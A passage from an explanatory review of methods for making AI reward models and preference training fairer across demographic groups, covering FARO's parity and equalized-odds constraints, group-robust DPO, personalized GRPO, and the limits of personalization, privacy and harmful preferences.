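In some tasks, the choice of annotators may hardly matter. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged the better course of action in each everyday scenario. Raters in all the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates, though groups with similar averages can still differ in particular scenarios.

### Adding fairness constraints to the reward

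Choi and colleagues leave the labels alone and change how training fits the reward to them. Their method, Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), starts from the probability that the reward model gives to the response an annotator chose:

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

One constraint, which they call demographic parity, requires the average of $p$ to be nearly the same for every group. For any two groups $i$ and $j$,

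$$|q_i - q_j| \le \gamma, \qquad q_i = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{group } i]$$

where $\gamma$ is the tolerance. Another, equalized odds, separates the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly ($c = 1$) from those it gets wrong ($c = 0$), and compares the groups within each set:

$$|q_{i,c} - q_{j,c}| \le \kappa, \qquad q_{i,c} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{group } i,\ c]$$

This requires the model's confidence to be equal across groups when it is right, and also equal across groups when it is wrong. A third constraint compares groups only among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter. For example, an educational chatbot could adapt its advice to a student's age but not to their gender.

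During training, FARO increases the penalty for each broken constraint until the model satisfies the constraint or the penalty reaches a cap. To save computation, FARO compares each group only with one reference group, so two other groups can differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance.

### Whether equal accuracy and equal predicted preference can coexist

The names of these constraints come from research on yes-or-no decisions, where the two usually conflict. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use an invented bank that screens mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of the young ones. Parity means that the bank approves the same share of both groups. Equalized odds means that it approves the same share of good applicants from each group ($t$) and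 the same share of bad ones ($f$). If a fraction $b$ of a group would repay, the bank approves $tb + f(1-b)$ of that group, so the two groups' approval rates differ by

$$(t - f)(b_1 - b_2)$$

Under equalized odds, the gap between two groups' approval rates is zero only if both groups repay equally often or the bank approves good and bad applicants at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the second case with a bank that approves 30 percent of all applicants without using the information in their applications. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) explains that a perfect screener would satisfy equalized odds but not parity when the groups' repayment rates differ.

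According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), the conflict with parity disappears if only the good applicants must be treated equally across groups. The bank could approve 60 percent of good applicants and 30 percent of all applicants in each group, but it would then have to approve 27 percent of the bad young applicants and 15 percent of the bad experienced ones.

For a reward, textbook parity would mean predicting that every group prefers, say, formal responses equally often, whether or not they do. FARO instead applies parity to $p$, the probability the reward gives to the response the person actually chose. A perfect reward would score near 1 for every group and satisfy parity, so the bank's dilemma doesn't apply.

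The two FARO constraints can still conflict. If the reward ranks a share $a_i$ of group $i$'s pairs correctly, then

$$q_i = a_i\, q_{i,1} + (1 - a_i)\, q_{i,0}$$

Suppose the average $p$ is 0.8 on correct pairs and 0.3 on incorrect pairs in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If the reward agrees with 70 percent of one group's choices and 50 percent of the other's, $q$ is 0.65 for the first group and 0.55 for the second, so parity fails. Both constraints can hold exactly only if the agreement disparity is zero, meaning the reward agrees with every group equally often. Equalized odds alone allows a large disparity.

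Where groups want opposite things, treating them equally can make the reward less informative. If every member of the majority prefers A and every member of the minority prefers B, one group's $p$ is $\sigma(d)$ and the other's is $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is A's score minus B's. On that pair alone, they are equal only when $d$ is zero. The reward then doesn't distinguish A from B, and the trained model falls back on whatever its reference model tended to write. Since FARO averages over all pairs, the reward could instead keep favouring A and either predict the minority's choices better on other questions or predict the majority's less well. Only a reward model that takes the group as an input, which Choi and colleagues allow, could satisfy both groups on such a pair.

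### What FARO achieved

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about people in which a biased model tends to give stereotyped answers. These are the bias scores on questions with too little information to answer, where lower is better:

| Model | Original | Parity | Equalized odds | Parity within similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
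| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy never fell by more than 2 points, and in one case it rose by 4. The researchers also had each reward model choose among ten generated responses. For Gemma, the chosen responses were 54 to 81 percent less toxic than ordinary ones, but for the other two models the reduction was under 10 percent.

Some of the improvement could come from the preference data alone, because the comparison is with the original language models rather than with a reward model trained on the same PRISM labels without constraints. A lower BBQ score also doesn't show that the reward fits any group of annotators better, because BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in a question, while PRISM's groups are the people who supplied the ratings.

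One test, which predicted employment from American census data, compared the parity constraint with an unconstrained model. The constraint cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, but left the equalized-odds gap at 0.11.

FARO guarantees a limit on the remaining gap, but one term in that limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples from the smallest group, so the guarantee weakens when any group has few labels. Bias in the reference model can also keep a fairer reward from producing a policy that is at least as fair, although Choi and colleagues argue that a fairer reward always does. If a video generator shows men 90 percent of the time, a neutral reward leaves that share unchanged. With a penalty weight of 1, a reward that favours women by 2.2 points brings it down to 50 percent.

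### Giving more weight to the group with the highest loss

An earlier method, from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, changes the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all pairs. Group robust preference optimization minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\pi \max_g\, L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

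where $D_g$ is the data from group $g$. Each group has a weight. At every step, the algorithm takes a pair from some group, raises that group's weight in proportion to $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the pair (adjusted for the size of the group) and $\eta$ sets the speed, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the model by an amount that depends on the group's weight. MaxMin-RLHF has a similar aim but first fits a separate reward for each group. Ramesh and colleagues skip that step and instead add the group's name to the prompt.

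The researchers tested a variant of the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The preferred response was each country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was a random other option. Compared with ordinary training of Gemma 2B, the method lowered the highest loss and brought the five groups closer together. Two countries received most of the extra weight. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they listed them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. The method therefore responds to how hard a group's preferences are to learn, which is a separate problem from how little data the group has.

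The algorithm can also respond to disagreement within a group, which training can't remove. If a group's members split 80 to 20 on every question, its loss can't fall below 0.50, while the loss for a group that splits 95 to 5 can fall to 0.20. The algorithm would keep favouring the more divided group even after the model had learned everything it could from that group's labels.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-served group may lower average performance, and suggest a setting that balances the two. This focus also doesn't always help that group more than other methods do. In *APPA* (2026), which also used survey answers, rewarding a model according to its lowest group score made the groups more equal, but the worst-served group scored lower than it did under a method that adjusted the groups' weights during training. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation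 in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), adaptive weights likewise served the worst-off group better than a plain average did. Using the highest group score could raise the average but leave that group worse off.

### Comparing each reward with the group's own history

Other researchers have changed the reinforcement learning itself. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, has the model write several responses to a prompt and judges each against the average of that batch. (The "group" in its name is the batch of responses, not a group of people.) Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare each response with past rewards for similar users:

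$$A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $R$ is the response's reward, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for preference group $p$. Training makes responses with a positive $A$ more likely. If rewards for one group average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a response that scores 0.4 has a positive $A$, while a response that scores 0.7 for a group that averages 0.8 has a negative $A$ despite its higher reward.

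Wang and colleagues at Apple argue that the ordinary method neglects some groups, but in their example their personalized method produces a training signal of the same average size. Responses succeed 90 percent of the time for one group, 10 percent for another and 50 percent for a third, and the average sizes are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 under both methods. They match because each group's past rewards have the same mean and spread as its current ones. The methods differ when all the responses to one prompt score alike. The ordinary method then produces no training signal, while the personalized one still encourages or discourages all the responses, depending on how the group usually scores.

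The main test used the film ratings site MovieLens. A model read a description of a user and their viewing history, then picked which of four films they watched next. The researchers sorted users into clusters by age, gender and occupation. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
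| Personalized, 1 cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Personalized, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Personalized, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| Personalized, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |
| Personalized, 10 clusters assigned at random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

The gain in accuracy is fairly convincing, although elsewhere Wang and colleagues report 65.8 versus 63.8 percent for what appears to be the same comparison. The evidence on fairness is weaker. They say random clusters should behave like a single cluster, but the gaps were 18.4 and 10.1 points, so differences of a few points between the other rows could easily be noise.

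The method also did better than ordinary training at writing book reviews and song descriptions suited to a user. An AI judge preferred its book reviews 67 to 75 percent of the time and its song descriptions 50 to 56 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.6 points. None of the tasks involved people's preferences between chatbot answers.

### Different rewards for different users

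Rescaling can't correct a reward that is wrong about a group, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation never changes which of two responses scores higher. If a pooled reward is higher for A than for B, a minority that prefers B will still get A. In the film test, the reward came from each user's own choice and the prompt described the user, so the model could already learn to answer people differently.

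A developer can do the same for a chatbot by fitting a separate reward to each group and using the one that matches the user. Suppose 80 percent of users prefer A and 20 percent prefer B. A model that always writes A satisfies 80 percent of them, while separate rewards would satisfy everyone if every user's group were guessed correctly. If the guess is right only 75 percent of the time in both groups, satisfaction rises from zero to 75 percent in the minority but falls from 100 to 75 percent in the majority. Overall satisfaction is then 75 percent, 5 points lower than if the model always wrote A.

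Guesses about preferences may well be that poor. When Gopinadh and colleagues sorted simulated raters' choices into three clusters, the clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This was although each simulated group had one clear taste, and real groups are far less uniform. If 60 percent of a religious group prefers B, a chatbot that gives every member B because of their religion disappoints the other 40 percent.

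Asking a language model to judge responses as a member of a small group may be a poor substitute for collecting labels from that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings from 23 open models with those of 971 people, who judged how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. When the prompt gave no profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile moved the models towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two characteristics, such as race and gender, made it worse.

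In one example, four women rated an angry comment about politicians who restrict what women can do with their bodies. Two rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to answer as a woman put 84 percent of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four people are too few to establish what women think, but the model's output was close to a single opinion and didn't reflect their disagreement.

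### Personal data

Sana and colleagues needed to know each annotator's religion, ethnicity and five other characteristics, and they note that public preference datasets seldom record this much. Even a perfectly representative panel of annotators can share a bias. To check for one, a developer would need a dataset that identifies annotators and also marks responses by gender or race, and Ferrara and colleagues know of no public dataset that does both.

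Removing names gives participants limited privacy protection. The PRISM data in the audit of reward models included only three Sikh participants, so religion together with age and country could easily identify one of them. Dividing people into finer groups fits them better, but it makes them easier to identify and leaves fewer labels per group.

Personalization extends the problem from annotators to users, who may not know that a chatbot has classified them. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see their group, change it or opt out. They also suggest federated learning, which keeps users' data on their own devices, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide whether a particular person's data was used. That noise would obscure small groups' preferences the most, because they have the fewest labels to average it out.

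A developer could add a setting that asks users how they want to be answered. Someone who requests short replies or a religious perspective doesn't otherwise have to reveal their education or faith, and nobody has to guess. But people who don't know about the setting would still get the default.

### Lost accuracy and harmful preferences

FaRM narrowed the gaps between groups but nearly doubled one reward model's error rate. Developers should therefore report each group's accuracy before and after a correction, as well as the gap between groups.

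Safety can suffer too, because methods that protect the worst-served group do so regardless of what that group wants. Suppose 2 percent of users want a chatbot to help them harass people. If the model refuses, they become the worst-served group, so worst-group training would keep adjusting the model in their favour. Learning a separate reward for each group would give them a chatbot that helps with harassment.

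A developer could exclude such preferences before training, but would have to decide which ones. It helps to consider whom each preference affects. A preference for replies in one's own dialect mostly affects the person who holds it, whereas a preference for abuse affects others. Many cases fall in between. Someone who wants a chatbot to present only their side of an ethnic conflict is choosing what they themselves read, but the result may also affect their neighbours. Representative panels could make these decisions with more legitimacy than a company's staff, though a majority might use them to exclude minority views that harm nobody.

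### One standard for everyone

These difficulties give developers a reason to keep a single standard of behaviour. Although their method is meant for personalization, Wang and colleagues warn that tailored answers could expose people to fewer perspectives, increase polarization, and help bad actors target misinformation at individual weaknesses. They suggest that consistent behaviour may be preferable for factual information and where safety is at stake. A single standard is also easier to publish and test, and the developer doesn't need to know who each user is.

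A single standard still favours some people over others. In the test by Occhipinti and colleagues, leaving demographics out of the prompt didn't make the models neutral. Because the standard is the same for everyone, a developer who never measures how it works for different groups may miss that some people regularly get answers that suit them less well.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because the same rule can produce different answers. A painkiller's maximum dose should be the same for everyone with the same medical needs, but the explanation can vary in length and language. The dispute remains for questions that involve both safety and what different people find helpful, such as whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, which the psychiatrists disagreed about. For these questions, setting a minimum for everyone and allowing variation above it seems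 more defensible than either uniform answers or full personalization.

### Matching corrections to faults

None of the corrections tested so far deals with every fault in the data. Distributional preference learning, for example, can flag responses that divide people, but it can't say whose preference to follow. This table covers the four main faults:

| Fault | What addresses it | What can't fix it alone |
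|---|---|---|
| Missing people | Recruiting them, with quotas and several channels | A lottery or weights within the existing pool; fairness constraints; AI judges given a demographic profile |
| Missing responses | Showing annotators deliberately varied responses | A representative panel; any reweighting of existing labels |
| Pooled labels | Separate rewards, if the model can tell which one applies; MaxMin-RLHF, if everyone must share one policy | A representative panel; constraints on a shared reward; rescaling a pooled reward for each group |
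| Scarce labels | More labels from the group; features learned from everyone's labels, as in SharedRep-RLHF | Heavier weights on the same few labels; separate rewards; FARO, whose guarantee weakens for small groups |
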